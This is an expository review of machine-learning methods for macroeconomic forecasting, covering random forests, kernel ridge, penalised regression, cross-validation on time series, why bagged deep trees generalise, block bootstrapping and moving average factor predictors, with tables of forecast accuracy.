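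A coefficient of 0.10, or 10 points, means the feature removes squared error equal to 10% of the target's variance. The effect on RMSE depends on the starting $R^2$. Going from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers RMSE by 7%, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by 29%.

### What nonlinearity added

The nonlinearity effect, estimated separately for all 25 pairs of target and horizon, was positive in almost every case and reached at most 23 points. It was significant at every horizon for industrial production and the spread, and in most cases for the other three targets. In a further regression that controls for economic conditions, nonlinearity in average conditions added 5.8 points over all horizons and 9.0 points at horizons of nine months or more. At those longer horizons, it added 13.5 points to models with the large dataset.

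The table gives RMSE relative to the AR at twelve months, for models tuned by K-fold cross-validation. The models "on factors" also include the target's own lags.

| Target | Linear factor model | Forest on factors | Kernel ridge on factors | Forest on own lags | Kernel ridge on own lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.87 |
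| Term spread | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Consumer prices | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Housing starts | 1.06 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

When both nonlinear methods used common factors, their effects almost never differed significantly, except for inflation, where the forest did better. The authors take this as a sign that the gain comes from nonlinearity in general. Repeating the exercise with boosted trees and neural networks also produced gains with the large dataset, but these were largest for inflation and housing starts rather than production and unemployment.

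The choice of method mattered much more when the only predictors were the target's own lags. Averaged over horizons, kernel ridge improved the forecasts of all five targets. The random forest improved forecasts of industrial production and inflation but worsened those of unemployment, the spread and housing starts. Its RMSE for the spread nine months ahead was 14% above the AR's. A likely reason is that trees poorly approximate the nearly linear relationship between many series and their own recent values.

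Forests using only the target's own lags did even worse in a quarterly version of the experiment. For GDP growth, their RMSE was 6% to 19% above the AR's, depending on the horizon and the tuning method. With common factors, the forest beat the AR for GDP, but the linear factor model was more accurate up to a year ahead. Two quarters ahead, the relative RMSE was 0.81 for the factor model and 0.91 for the forest. The forest was more accurate than the factor model only at eight quarters, with a relative RMSE of 0.86 against 1.00. The nonlinearity effect was significant for investment, income and inflation, but not for GDP or consumption.

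In the monthly data, the forest's advantage over the linear factor model mostly grew with the horizon. For unemployment, the forest's RMSE was level with the factor model's at one month, 8% lower at 12 months and 14% lower at 24. For housing starts, its advantage grew from zero to 23%. For inflation, however, the forest's advantage peaked at 17% at nine months, and at 24 months its RMSE was 6% higher than the factor model's. One month ahead, nonlinearity helped little for most targets, and kernel ridge on factors had an RMSE 38% higher than the AR's for the spread.

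Nonlinear models did best when macroeconomic uncertainty was high, credit was tight or house prices were falling. Among models with the large dataset, a rise of one standard deviation in uncertainty added about 35 points to the nonlinearity effect at the longer horizons. With an effect of only 13.5 points in average conditions, this estimate implies that nonlinear models do worse than linear ones in calm periods, but it assumes a straight-line relationship, which is probably too crude to support that conclusion. The authors also found that nonlinearity helped even more in expansions than in recessions. They suggest that the models capture how financial stress amplifies shocks. Canadian data for 2000–2017 loosely fit this explanation, since nonlinearity had a smaller effect there and Canada had no housing bust.

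### Why penalties did not beat common factors

Eighteen of the models replace the usual small set of factors with a LASSO, ridge or elastic net penalty. They apply it to the raw series and their lags, to all the principal components of the series, or to all the principal components of the series and lags together. On average, none of these beat the factor model, and sparse models, which drop most predictors, lowered $R^2$ by up to 20 points. For inflation over twelve months, relative RMSE was 0.87 for the factor model, 1.06 for LASSO on the raw series and 1.29 for ridge. Penalised models were more accurate in some cases. Ridge and LASSO applied to principal components gave the best forecasts of industrial production one and three months ahead.

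The reason is probably that macroeconomic series move together, so a few factors capture most of the useful information. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, cite a theoretical result that ridge and factor models become equivalent in large samples when predictors are strongly correlated. If factors reduce the dimension well, a forest that receives them has little need to select predictors, so its gain over the linear factor model must come mainly from functional form.

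This ranking of linear methods does not always hold. In the inflation study by Medeiros and colleagues, ridge clearly beat the AR and factor models for the twelve-month total, which is the same target apart from scaling by a constant. That study used a later test period and a rolling window, and it added up monthly forecasts instead of predicting the total directly. Any of these differences could have affected the ranking, so the case for factor models over penalised regression is weaker for inflation than the averages suggest.

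Changing the loss function did not help either. Support vector regression ignores errors below a threshold and penalises larger ones in proportion to their size rather than their square. It usually forecast worse than otherwise similar models that used squared errors, particularly in recessions.

### Cross-validation when neighbouring months are alike

Cross-validation picks a model's settings by testing them on data held back from the fit. The K-fold version in this study splits the training months at random into five groups, fits the model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has been used for testing. The alternative holds back the last quarter of the training sample and forecasts it from earlier data only, updating the model every twelve months. The study repeats the tuning every two years.

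K-fold cross-validation looks risky for time series. If the target is growth over twelve months, the outcomes for two neighbouring dates share eleven of those months. When random splitting puts one date in the training data and the other in the test data, a model that has merely memorised the first will appear to predict the second. Theory supports K-fold when a model's errors are uncorrelated over time, but twelve-month forecasts cover overlapping periods, so their errors are normally correlated.

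Time-ordered validation tests settings on one recent stretch of history, which may contain no recession. Larger models tended to do better in recessions and smaller ones in expansions, so settings that suited the latest expansion could fail in the next recession.

In the monthly data, the second problem turned out to be worse. For the linear models, the authors compared each method with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a formula that rewards fit and penalises extra coefficients. The differences, in points of $R^2$, were:

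| Tuning method, compared with BIC | Monthly, own lags | Monthly, large dataset | Quarterly, own lags | Quarterly, large dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-fold | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −8.3 |
| Time-ordered | −1.3 | −1.4 | +1.0 | −6.7 |

Both monthly losses from time-ordered validation are significant, but neither monthly K-fold figure is. Across all the models that used both methods, K-fold was at least as good as time-ordered validation for nearly every target and horizon. Most of its advantage came during recessions, in forecasts of industrial production, unemployment and the spread.

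The quarterly results don't support the paper's general claim that K-fold cross-validation is the best practice. With the large dataset, both kinds of cross-validation were significantly worse than BIC, and K-fold had the larger loss. Quarterly samples have a third as many observations as monthly ones, which may make any form of validation less reliable. The results also provide little evidence about tuning the forest itself, because the paper fixed mtry at a third of the predictors and cross-validation mainly chose how many lags and factors to supply.

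### What compression leaves untested

In the large-dataset models, the forest received at most ten common factors, plus lags of these factors and of the target. Even the longest lags allowed gave only about 140 columns, fewer than the number of months in the shortest training sample. The same lags of all 134 raw series would give more than 1,700 columns. The experiment therefore shows how a forest performs on a compressed dataset, but not whether it could find the useful columns in the uncompressed one. The experiment would also miss any nonlinearity involving a single series that the factors barely reflect.

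Goulet Coulombe and colleagues chose this design deliberately. In a 2019 draft, they argued that nonlinear models are feasible with wide datasets only if the forecaster compresses the data first, because most of them work by creating extra regressors. This is a good argument against adding squares and products of every series, but it is less convincing for forests, which search the existing columns one at a time.

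Chi and colleagues later did a similar decomposition with neural networks, using 130 monthly US series, and reached a different conclusion about nonlinearity. They forecast the whole range of possible changes in unemployment, choosing the settings on data for 1980–1999 and testing them on 2000–2024. One test was of the 95th percentile, which the change in unemployment should exceed only 5% of the time. With the amount of shrinkage that had worked best before 2000, the network's loss was 17% below that of a forecast that ignored all predictors. A linear version did at least as well, with a loss 28% below. Without shrinkage, both models had losses nearly 30% above that of the forecast without predictors.

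The importance of shrinkage is compatible with the earlier study, where common factors already provided regularisation. The two studies are harder to reconcile on nonlinearity. Both found that it helped little in forecasting unemployment one month ahead. A year ahead, Chi and colleagues still got nearly identical linear and nonlinear forecasts, whereas in the earlier study the forest on factors clearly beat the linear factor model. Chi and colleagues used small networks instead of forests or kernels, and a loss function that gives large errors less weight, so their result does not refute the earlier one, but it does suggest that the gain from nonlinearity depends on the method and the scoring rule.

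Other recent work also suggests that the kind of nonlinearity matters. *LGB+* (2026), which compares a new boosted-tree method with other models, reports relative RMSEs for unemployment one quarter ahead of 0.86 for the forest and 1.29 for kernel ridge in 2007–2019. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which estimates Singapore's current GDP growth, reports that forests and boosted trees did poorly in highly volatile periods, while ridge and elastic net stayed accurate. That is nearly the opposite of the US finding that nonlinear models help most when uncertainty is high.

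## Why fully grown trees can still predict well out of sample

Random forests often predict well even though they nearly always fit their training data much better than new data, a gap that forecasters usually treat as a warning of overfitting. *To Bag is to Prune* (Goulet Coulombe, 2020) documents this on 20 datasets, six of them macroeconomic. Those six each cover 212 quarters and have about 600 predictors. The training data are the first 70% of the quarters, and the test period runs from before the 2001 recession to 2014. The table gives $R^2$, which is negative when a model predicts worse than a constant equal to the average outcome.

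| Target | Forest, training | Forest, test | LASSO, training | LASSO, test | AR, test | Factor model, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 quarter ahead | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| GDP growth, 2 quarters | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| Unemployment change, 1 quarter | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Unemployment change, 2 quarters | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
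| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Inflation, 2 quarters | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

For GDP and unemployment, the forest predicted better than LASSO, even though its training and test scores were far apart and LASSO's were close. The inflation results are less clear. Even the AR model, which has only two lags, scored 0.73 in training but 0.33 in testing one quarter ahead, so something besides overfitting lowered the test scores.

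Much of the forest's training fit is automatic. Each quarter is in the bootstrap samples of about 63% of the trees, and a fully grown tree reproduces every outcome in its own sample. Suppose the outcomes are pure noise and the other 37% of the trees predict roughly the average. The forest's fitted value then lies 63% of the way from the average to the actual outcome, which leaves 37% of the deviation unexplained and gives a training $R^2$ of $1-0.37^2=0.86$. One of the 20 datasets, on forest fires, comes close to this case, with a forest $R^2$ of 0.81 in training and −0.11 on new data. A high training fit is therefore weak evidence that a forest predicts either well or badly. It is harder to explain why trees that have memorised so much noise don't spoil the forecast.

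### Early splits survive later ones

Goulet Coulombe's explanation starts from the greedy way trees grow. A tree never revises a split, so later splits can only subdivide the groups that earlier ones created. If the first few splits capture real structure and the rest fit noise, the later splits leave that structure intact.

Least squares, by contrast, estimates all its coefficients jointly. With 100 observations and independent, normally distributed regressors, the variance of each coefficient is proportional to $1/(100-p-1)$, where $p$ is the number of regressors. Adding 80 useless regressors to 10 useful ones raises this factor from 1/89 to 1/9, which makes the variance of each useful coefficient about ten times as large.

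The later splits still do harm unless their errors cancel. Consider a group of $N$ observations in which only noise remains, so that $y_i=\mu+\varepsilon_i$. The best prediction for a new case is the group's average. A fully grown tree keeps splitting until each observation has its own leaf, and it predicts the single outcome in the leaf where the new case lands. If the trees are ideally randomised, that outcome is a random draw from the $N$ available. With a large number $B$ of trees, each outcome turns up about $B/N$ times, so the forest predicts

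$$\hat\mu\approx\frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{B}{N}\,y_1+\dots+\frac{B}{N}\,y_N\right)=\frac{y_1+\dots+y_N}{N}.$$

If four quarters have growth of 1, 2, 4 and 5%, and about 100 of a forest's 400 trees predict each value, the forest predicts $(100+200+400+500)/400=3\%$, the average of the four. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, a single tree has an expected squared error of $2\sigma^2$ on a new case, with $\sigma^2$ from the new case's own noise and $\sigma^2$ from the noise in the training outcome it returns. The forest's expected squared error is $1.25\sigma^2$, the same as for a tree that stopped splitting at the right point. In this sense, bagging prunes the trees. It does not prune them on the training quarters, because every tree trained on a quarter returns that quarter's actual outcome.

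This protection has a drawback, because a tree can't undo a bad early split either. Borup and colleagues derive how often bad early splits occur when strong predictors are rare.

### Testing the argument

The first experiment compares two ways of fitting a linear regression. The simulated data have 100 observations and 10 useful regressors, and the signal has twice the variance of the noise. Goulet Coulombe adds a growing number of useless regressors and averages 50 models, each with its own set of useless ones. Ordinary least squares always receives the useful regressors, while the greedy version, which adds one regressor at a time without revising earlier coefficients, has to find them. Greedy least squares still did far better. The error of ordinary least squares rose sharply as the number of useless regressors approached 90, where the model fits the training data perfectly. It fell again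 beyond that point but remained orders of magnitude higher than the greedy version's, which depended much less on the number of regressors. Averaging alone is evidently not enough to make an overfitted model predict well out of sample.

The second experiment varies the depth of trees on five kinds of simulated data, with 400 observations for training and 400 for testing. A single tree predicted worse once it grew past some depth, but the forest did not at either of two noise levels. Goulet Coulombe also built a forest with each tree grown on a separate sample, which is the ideal that bootstrapping imitates. As depth increased, the accuracy of the ordinary forest moved almost in parallel with that of the ideal forest.

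If greedy fitting and randomisation are responsible, other greedy methods should benefit too. Two candidates are boosting and multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a method that adds bent lines to a regression one at a time. Both normally need a tuned stopping point. Goulet Coulombe lets them run far past it and averages 100 versions, each built on a random part of the data, with random restrictions on the predictors and noisy copies of the predictors added for variety. The results, named Booging and MARSquake, had these test $R^2$s:

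| Target | Boosting, tuned | Booging | MARS, tuned | MARS, overfitted | MARSquake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 quarter ahead | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.00 | −9.08 | −0.12 |
| GDP growth, 2 quarters | 0.15 | 0.18 | −0.40 | −4.37 | −0.37 |
| Unemployment change, 1 quarter | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.65 | −0.72 | 0.68 |
| Unemployment change, 2 quarters | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.16 | −0.80 | 0.26 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.37 | −0.57 | 0.34 |
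| Inflation, 2 quarters | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.39 | −2.50 | 0.42 |

Booging matched or beat tuned boosting on every target. The test period had only about 64 quarters, however, and the difference was statistically significant just for inflation two quarters ahead. MARSquake undid most of the loss in accuracy from overfitting, but its GDP forecasts were still useless. The method also worked on Florida crime data with 90 observations and 97 predictors, where MARSquake scored 0.80 and tuned MARS scored 0.70.

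These comparisons support the general mechanism more strongly than the specific advice to leave a forest's trees unpruned. The real-data tests include the forest only at its default settings, so they don't show whether shallower trees would have forecast GDP or inflation better. For inflation two quarters ahead, a single pruned tree scored 0.45 against the forest's 0.28.

The same approach doesn't work for LASSO, because it re-estimates its coefficients as the penalty falls. Boosting is an intermediate case, since a later step can cancel an earlier one. A tree's split affects everything below it and can't be undone, which Goulet Coulombe sees as the reason resampling makes trees differ so much.

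### Rival explanations

Breiman's original explanation was a bound on the forest's error that falls as individual trees become more accurate and rises as they become more correlated. The bound applies to any randomised ensemble, including the averaged least squares models that did badly above. Their poor result is consistent with it, since inaccurate models with similar errors should average poorly. The greedy argument adds a way to predict which methods will produce accurate and dissimilar models, which the bound doesn't provide.

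Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, instead compare mtry to the penalty in ridge regression. They prove a result for a simpler ensemble that averages least squares regressions, each using $m$ of the $p$ regressors drawn at random. If the regressors are orthogonal, then as the number of regressions grows,

$$\hat\beta^{\text{ens}}\to\frac{m}{p}\,\hat\beta^{\text{OLS}}=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\hat\beta^{\text{OLS}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{p-m}{m}.$$

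Drawing a third of the regressors therefore shrinks every coefficient to a third of its size, as ridge would with $\lambda=2$. When each regression also selects the best regressors from its draw, the useful ones are included more often, so their coefficients shrink less. Shrinkage should help most when the data are noisy. In simulations, forests that considered a third of the predictors at each split beat bagging when the signal was weak and lost to it when the signal was strong. When Mentch and Zhou added noise to 15 real datasets, the forest's advantage over bagging grew in nearly all of them.

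Goulet Coulombe objects that a ridge penalty also lowers the training fit, so shrinkage can't explain the gap between training and test scores. His own tree simulations also count against the shrinkage account, because deep trees did no harm even when each split could use nine-tenths of the predictors, which is close to plain bagging. Shrinkage through mtry therefore explains well when a forest beats bagging, but bagging already prevents much of the overfitting.

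Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* that forests work because they interpolate, meaning that they fit every training case perfectly. A mislabelled case then affects only nearby predictions, while averaging smooths the predictions everywhere else. Interpolation can't fully explain why forests work for macroeconomic forecasting. As Mentch and Zhou point out, a regression forest grown on bootstrap samples practically never interpolates, because its average for each training case includes trees that did not train on that case and predict a different value.

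The idea that forests confine noise to small neighbourhoods survives that objection, and Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, found a way to measure it. At a given point $x$, their measure turns the forest's weights on past outcomes, $w_i(x)$, into an effective number of neighbours,

$$k(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i(x)^2}.$$

If one observation has all the weight, $k$ is 1. In the leaf of four quarters above, each quarter has a weight of ¼, so $k$ is 4.

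A small example shows why $k$ differs between old and new cases. Suppose there are two training quarters, one with low credit growth, low inflation and an outcome of 2, the other with high credit growth, high inflation and an outcome of 6. A split on either predictor separates them perfectly, so some trees use credit growth and others use inflation. Every tree predicts both training outcomes exactly. For a new quarter with low credit growth and high inflation, the trees that split on credit growth predict 2 and those that split on inflation predict 6. If the two kinds of tree are equally common, the forest predicts 4. The effective number of neighbours, $k$, is therefore one at the training points and two at the new one.

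In simulations with 500 observations, Curth and colleagues turned off bootstrapping and grew full trees. The forest always had one effective neighbour on training data but more on new data, where the number rose with more trees and a smaller mtry. A similar gap appeared in forests that did not interpolate, so interpolation isn't necessary for the behaviour that Wyner and colleagues described. Forests whose trees had up to 100, 200 or 500 leaves had nearly identical errors on new data, despite very different training errors. This result independently supports Goulet Coulombe's claim that depth matters little.

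Pruning alone can't explain why the forest did much better than the best-pruned single tree in Goulet Coulombe's simulations. He conjectures that averaging also corrects for mistakes in early splits, which a single tree passes on to every split below. Curth and colleagues found that forests outperformed trees on new cases even when the outcomes contained no noise. Their explanation is that an average of many trees, each a step function, can take shapes that no single tree can.

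### When shallower trees are better

The leaf-average result requires ideal randomisation. Without it, a forest fitted to pure noise can have fewer effective neighbours than observations. With 100 observations and 20 effective neighbours, for example, noise gives the predictions a variance of $\sigma^2/20$, compared with $\sigma^2/100$ for the overall average. The difference is negligible when the signal is strong, but when the signal's variance is only $0.05\sigma^2$, the noise in the predictions has as much variance as the signal.

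Zhou and Mentch (*Trees, Forests, Chickens, and Eggs*, 2021) found this pattern in simulations with signal-to-noise ratios from 0.05 to 6. With 100 observations and 10 predictors, forests of shallow trees predicted best at ratios of 0.05 and 0.14, and error rose as trees grew deeper. At 0.42 and above, deeper trees predicted better. Results were similar but less regular with 1,000 predictors and 100 observations, the design closest to macroeconomic data.

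Goulet Coulombe's depth simulations used signal-to-noise ratios of 1 and 4, so their results don't conflict with Zhou and Mentch's. Macroeconomic growth rates may well be noisier than that. At a ratio of $s$, a perfect model has an $R^2$ of $s/(1+s)$, and the best test $R^2$ of any model for GDP growth two quarters ahead was 0.20. If that were everything the predictors could explain, the ratio would be 0.25, in the range where Zhou and Mentch found that shallower trees did better. Growing full trees is a sensible default for a forecaster with too little data to tune their depth, but it isn't clearly the best choice for targets like this one.

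### The dispute over double descent

In some models, test error falls as the model grows, rises as it approaches a perfect fit to the training data, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, called this curve double descent and reported it for random forests as well as neural networks. Their forest experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They gave a single tree more leaves until it fitted the training data perfectly, then added more trees of that size. Test error peaked near the point where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

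Several critics object that the horizontal axis of that graph combines two different changes. Adding leaves makes a tree more flexible, whereas adding trees only makes the average more stable. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), an earlier paper by Curth and colleagues, varied the two separately. With the number of trees fixed, adding leaves reduced error at first, but error then levelled off or rose. Adding trees while keeping the number of leaves fixed reduced error until it levelled off. The second descent appeared only when the two curves were joined end to end. Zhou and Mentch showed that the benefit of adding trees does not depend on perfect fit. On the same kind of images, adding trees also sharply reduced the error of forests whose trees had just 10 leaves each.

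A fairer test varies tree depth while keeping the number of trees fixed. Buschjäger and Morik did this in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests* (2021), using 256 trees with up to 16,384 leaves each. Error fell steadily on every dataset but one, which showed slight overfitting.

The dispute has not quite ended. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) again reports a pronounced peak for forests on digit images, and a larger one when the training labels are random. But it uses the same two-part axis, so the peak occurs at the end of the single-tree phase. It also scores predictions by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and a single fully grown tree always makes confident predictions. These results give forecasters no reason to worry about using too many trees.

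### What serial dependence changes

So far we have assumed that observations are independent draws from one process and that new data come from the same process. Economic data routinely violate the first assumption, and they violate the second when the economy changes, as it did in the pandemic.

The ordinary bootstrap draws each quarter separately. This preserves the relation between predictors and outcome, because a tree ignores the order of its rows and each row already contains the lags that the forecaster supplied. The damage is therefore smaller than some of the literature suggests. For example, Zhang, Lu and Zheng (2025) write in *A Simple and Effective Random Forest Modelling for Nonlinear Time Series Data* that shuffling disrupts temporal dependence and leads to a misspecified model. Drawing quarters separately does make the bootstrap samples a worse imitation of fresh samples, and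 the pruning argument relies on that imitation. Among 166 quarters, the chance that a bootstrap sample misses every quarter of a six-quarter recession is about 0.2%. Nearly every tree is therefore grown on data from every recession, and the trees differ less than trees grown on separate histories would.

Serial dependence also makes the out-of-bag error, the error on the quarters that each tree's sample omits, too low. With the ordinary bootstrap, an omitted quarter has at least one of its two neighbours in the sample 87% of the time, and a tree can do well on the omitted quarter by predicting the neighbour's value. As with K-fold cross-validation, the problem is worse for growth over long horizons.

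Block resampling draws runs of consecutive quarters instead. For a series of length $T$ and blocks of length $\ell$, the usual version lists all $T-\ell+1$ overlapping blocks, draws $T/\ell$ of them (rounded up) with replacement, and joins them. With 166 quarters and two-year blocks, the chance that a tree misses the whole six-quarter recession rises to about 17%, and an omitted quarter has a neighbour in the sample only about 24% of the time. Blocks therefore make the trees more varied and the out-of-bag error more realistic, but they add no new recessions to the data.

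It is less clear whether blocks improve forecasts. In *Random Forests for Time Series*, Goehry, Yan and colleagues (2023) developed block-based forests and tested them on electricity demand. Zhang and colleagues later compared such a forest with the ordinary one on 21 days of British COVID-19 cases. The block version's RMSE was 6% lower with 7 lags as predictors but 3% higher with 14 and 4% higher with 21. The block version also got worse in their simulations when they supplied more lags than necessary, which is a concern for anyone with hundreds of lagged predictors. *Opening the Black Box* kept the ordinary bootstrap for its one-step forecasts of Singapore's GDP because blocks would have added complexity.

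Other researchers have proposed alternatives to both methods. In *AR-Sieve Bootstrap for the Random Forest and a simulation-based comparison with rangerts*, Fokam, Jentsch and colleagues (2024) fit an autoregression and resample its residuals to generate artificial time series. Zhang and colleagues keep the full series and give every observation a random weight in each tree. Their method had the lowest error in the COVID-19 comparison for every number of lags tested, but the test used only three weeks of data, which is very little.

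### What the consistency theorems cover

An estimator is consistent if its predictions converge to the true regression function as the sample grows. Scornet, Biau and Vert (2015) gave the first such proof for Breiman's algorithm, assuming independent data, a fixed number of predictors and a true function that is the sum of separate effects of each predictor. *Random forests for time-dependent processes* (Goehry, 2020) extended the proof to stationary series whose dependence fades over time. *Modeling of time series using random forests* (Davis and Nielsen, 2020) proved consistency for a large class of forests on nonlinear autoregressions, in which a series depends on its own recent past.

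Other theorems allow the number of predictors to grow. *Asymptotic Properties of High-Dimensional Random Forests* (2020) gives a rate of convergence for the original algorithm, provided that at every node some split removes at least a fixed share of the remaining variation. That condition fails if two predictors matter only in combination, so that splitting on either one alone does not reduce the variation. Klusowski and Tian (2021), in *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees*, cover additive functions with far more predictors than observations, but the trees must stay shallow enough that $2^K\log(np)/n$ approaches zero, where $K$ is the depth. With $n = 166$ quarters, $p = 1{,}984$ predictors and roughly one leaf per quarter, this expression is about 12.7.

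Zhang and colleagues combine the two strands. Their theorem covers time series with at least as many predictors, in proportion, as observations. It assumes a stationary process, very few informative predictors and a minimum leaf size $k$ that grows fast enough for

$$\frac{(\log T)^{3/2}(\log p)^{1/2}}{k^{1/2}}\to 0 .$$

With $T=166$ and $p=1{,}984$, the numerator is about 32, so even a ratio of 1 would require leaves of about 1,000 quarters, six times the whole sample. The theorem therefore offers no practical assurance for a quarterly forecast, and it does not apply to trees with one observation per leaf. Its error bound is no tighter for a forest than for a single tree, so it doesn't capture the benefit of averaging. Zhang and colleagues describe this gap as an open problem.

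## Compressing lags into moving average factors: quarterly US forecasts, 2003–2014

Averaging many trees limits the harm from useless splits, but it doesn't give any tree more data to split. If every split divides its node evenly, 166 quarters become two nodes of 83, then four of about 42, and after four rounds each node has only about 10 quarters. A relationship that takes several splits to express, such as one that depends on the average of several lags, therefore leaves few quarters in each node for further splits.

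In *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, drafted in 2019 and published in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2024, Goulet Coulombe proposes computing such averages before growing the trees. The paper also puts a small regression in each leaf.

### Why raw lags serve trees badly

Suppose unemployment rises whenever the average of some series over the past three quarters is below zero. If the forest has that average as a predictor, a single split captures the rule. If it has only the three separate lags, the best single split is on the middle one. For a normally distributed series with autocorrelations of 0.3 at one quarter and 0.09 at two, that split is wrong in about 22% of quarters, because the middle lag and the average have opposite signs. Correcting these errors takes further splits on the other two lags, made separately in each half of the data. The random draw of predictors makes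 this harder because any given lag is available at only some of the splits.

For decades, economists using linear models have restricted the coefficients on a series' lags, for example by requiring neighbouring lags to have similar ones, so that eight lags use up far fewer than eight degrees of freedom. Trees have no coefficients to restrict, so Goulet Coulombe builds the restriction into the predictor columns. The fitting procedure then determines whether the forest uses those columns.

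### What a moving average factor is

A moving average factor (MAF) is a principal component computed across the lags of one series. A common factor summarises many series at one date, whereas a MAF summarises one series over many dates. For series $k$ with $P$ lags, it is a weighted sum

$$M_{t,k}=\sum_{p=1}^{P}w_{p,k}\,X_{t-p,k},$$

with weights from the same calculation as for common factors. Goulet Coulombe uses eight lags and keeps two MAFs per series.

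Three lags are enough to show what the calculation produces. If the series has autocorrelations of 0.9 at one quarter and 0.81 at two, the correlation matrix of its lags is

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0.81\\0.9&1&0.9\\0.81&0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights of each component solve $Rw=\lambda w$, and $\lambda/3$ is the component's share of the total variance.

| Component | Latest lag | Middle lag | Oldest lag | $\lambda$ | Share of variance |
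|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 2.74 | 91% |
| Second | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.19 | 6% |
| Third | 0.42 | −0.81 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 2% |

The first component is almost a plain average, and the second is the latest value minus the oldest, so two columns show how high the series has been and which way it has moved.

Ordinary least squares would make the same forecasts from all three components as from the three lags, but a forest would not, because each split uses only one column. A split on the average combines all three lags, so no single split on a lag can reproduce it. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues describe the same effect as a change in shrinkage, because the forest's ridge-like shrinkage now applies to the new columns instead of the separate lags. They later proposed a more demanding transformation, the moving average rotation (MARX), which replaces the lags with averages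 over the latest 1, 2, …, $P$ periods.

Two MAFs keep about 90% of the variance of eight lags if the series' autocorrelations start at 0.9 and decline geometrically, but only about 40% if they start at 0.3. In the second case, the first MAF is still an average, with more than twice as much weight on the middle lags as on the ends, so it can be useful even though it discards most of the variance. If a series tends to reverse itself each quarter, the weights alternate in sign, and the first MAF is no longer an average of recent values. This could happen with price indexes in FRED-QD, because the dataset's benchmark code turns them into changes in inflation.

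Like common factors, MAFs are constructed without using the target. They summarise the lags, and fitting the forest determines which summaries help. But they are easy to interpret, since a MAF of building permits is a smoothed version of that series.

### The new set of columns

Goulet Coulombe combines the MAFs with several other kinds of predictor.

| Candidate predictors | Columns | Reason for including them |
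|---|---|---|
| 8 lags of the target | 8 | Behaviour that depends on the target's own past |
| Time trend | 1 | Permanent changes in the economy |
| 2 lags of each of 248 series | 496 | Sudden switches |
| 8 lags of 5 common factors | 40 | Movements shared by many series |
| 2 MAFs of each series | 496 | Slower movements in single series |
| Total | 1,041 | |

This is about half the 1,984 columns of the raw dataset, but predictors still outnumber quarterly observations by more than six to one in the first training sample. Compression does change the available splits, since one split can now use a two-year average, a shared movement across the economy or a calendar date.

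The set contains the same information several times over. A forest can cope with overlapping columns, so the forecaster can both compress the data and keep individual series. Borup and colleagues instead use LASSO to discard columns before growing the forest.

Duplication also makes the forest less sensitive to mtry. Goulet Coulombe got nearly identical results with a tenth, a fifth, a third or half of the columns drawn at each split. The dataset has more than 20 labour-market series, and if 20 of them contain the same information, a draw of one third of the columns excludes them all with probability $(2/3)^{20}$, or 0.03%. The time trend has no substitutes, so Goulet Coulombe's software lets the user raise the trend's chance of being drawn.

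### The forest on raw and engineered columns

The experiment covers six targets: GDP growth, the change in unemployment, the change in the one-year interest rate, inflation, housing starts, and the gap between the ten-year Treasury rate and the federal funds rate. Each model predicts the target's value one, two, four, six or eight quarters ahead. The table gives RMSE relative to the four-lag AR for 2003–2014, first for the forest trained on eight raw lags of every series and then for the forest trained on the new columns.

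| Target | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 6 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.94 → 0.86 | 0.99 → 0.91 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Unemployment | 1.00 → 0.85 | 0.98 → 0.85 | 0.96 → 0.87 | 1.01 → 0.94 | 1.01 → 0.95 |
| Inflation | 0.98 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.82 | 0.94 → 0.85 | 1.01 → 0.88 | 1.44 → 0.88 |
| Term spread | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.98 → 0.80 | 0.92 → 0.83 |
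| Housing starts | 0.92 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 1.01 | 0.97 → 1.01 | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.99 |
| Interest rate | 1.17 → 1.11 | 1.00 → 0.93 | 1.03 → 1.04 | 1.00 → 0.93 | 1.03 → 0.96 |

The new columns improved 20 of the 30 forecasts, worsened eight and left two unchanged. The average ratio fell from 0.98, hardly better than the AR, to 0.92. For unemployment, the paper's text reports a gain of roughly 15% over the raw forest at all horizons, but its table shows the gain shrinking from 15% at one quarter to 6% at eight. For inflation, the new forest's RMSE was 12% to 18% below the AR's. Forecasts of housing starts worsened at four of the five horizons.

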